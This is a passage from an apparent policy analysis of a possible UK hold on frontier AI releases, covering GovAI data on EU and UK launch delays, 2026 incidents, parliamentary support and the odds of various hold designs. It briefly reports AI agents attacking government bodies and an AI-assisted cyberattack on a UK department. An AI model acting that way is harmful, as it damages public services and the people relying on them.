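Developers might also respond to a hold by launching late in Britain or not at all. The best evidence on this is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It compares EU and UK release dates with US ones for 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026.

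| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay to a model while it ranked highest | 71 days, for Claude 3 Opus's web app | None |

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases it found to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, limited language support or a product that wasn't ready. The main legal obstacle was data protection law, especially as it applies to training on personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had caused delays, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026, after the study period.

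Companies themselves blame a wider range of laws. In 2024 Apple cited the EU's Digital Markets Act for a delayed launch, OpenAI cited the AI Act and Meta cited data protection law, according to Taylor Wessing (2024). A company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it for a delay that also has technical causes. This could affect GovAI's findings too, because it worked from public sources, which include the companies' own explanations.

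Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more release delays. GovAI thinks this is likely because the EU enforces its rules more aggressively and has been slower to issue guidance on how they apply to AI. If that is right, a hold with published thresholds and a firm end date would deter developers less than a vague power with no time limit. But GovAI's study can't show how many developers would skip Britain to avoid a compulsory wait, and they would lose a smaller market by skipping Britain than by skipping the EU.

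Delays had also become less common. GovAI found no publicly released model that developers delayed or withheld from either market in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier than European regulation. The US order that took Fable 5 offline in June supports this.

### Pressure to legislate

The incidents of 2026 have made inaction harder to defend. Breese reports that AI agents from American developers attacked government bodies in Australia, the US and Canada. In November a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said its speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI. AISI warned in its letter to ministers that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s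 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

The attack on the department is weak evidence for a release hold in particular, because investigators hadn't established who was responsible and the attackers might have used a model that had been available for months. It probably mattered more politically. One commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thought it had taken the attack and AISI's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

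The public appears to support regulation. Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that the Ada Lovelace Institute had found 89% support for an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, while 48% rejected lighter rules to keep pace with other countries. The second figure, just short of a majority, is closer to the choice ministers face, because people can want a regulator without wanting to wait longer than Americans for a new model.

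Support in Parliament for AI regulation crosses party lines. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. More than 100 parliamentarians had joined ControlAI's call for binding rules by December 2025, and the campaign urged Starmer to resist American pressure (City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*). In *When AI is subject to less regulation than your fridge*, Hermer, Labour's former attorney general, calls for rigorous regulation now. But supporters want different laws. In the June debate, Lord Holmes, a Conservative, asked for a single Act covering every sector, while Lord Harper wanted a short Act that left the work to existing regulators.

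Some developers are also asking for rules. In a November essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that AI legislation include testing, audits, independent evaluators and ways to manage the pace of frontier development (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*). This makes it harder for ministers to claim that the industry would reject any restraint. But a developer that wants all its competitors to slow down may object to a delay that applies only in Britain.

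### Which kind of hold could pass

Full pre-clearance is the least likely option, with probably less than a one in ten chance of becoming law by the end of 2028. Ministers would have to abandon their preference for regulating at the point of use, set up an approval body with enough testers to avoid a queue, and accept a confrontation with Washington if it again asked developers to withhold models. A disaster could change their minds. An American approval law could too, because developers would then be preparing the evidence anyway.

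A short standstill is more likely, with perhaps a one in four chance over the same period. If the testing clause becomes law, Parliament could extend it to forbid a developer from supplying a model to UK customers for up to two weeks while the regulator examines the test results. Ministers could reasonably describe that as targeted and proportionate, and American companies would tolerate it more readily than an open-ended review. But the government has dismissed the value of blocking access in an emergency, so it would have to explain why a two-week block in Britain was worthwhile.

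The current session began in May 2026, so a bill in the next one might not appear until well into 2027. The cyber bill has already taken more than a year, even though it began with the government's full support. Parliament could pass a short emergency Act within days of a serious attack, but ministers would have little time to consider time limits, appeals or open-weight models.

A hold agreed with allies would best answer the government's objection, because attackers couldn't use the model from another participating country. It also suits Burnham's plans for the G20, but the leaders' summit is not until 27–28 November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long to act. The G20 includes China and Russia as well as the United States, so the Manchester Compact is more likely to contain shared principles and testing standards than a binding power to stop releases.

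A smaller arrangement might be achievable sooner. UK law could let the regulator stop a launch in Britain whenever the developer's home government had formally asked for a delay. The developer would already be under pressure to wait, so it would have little reason to single out Britain for a late launch. However, this would not protect Britain from an American model that worried AISI but not the US government.
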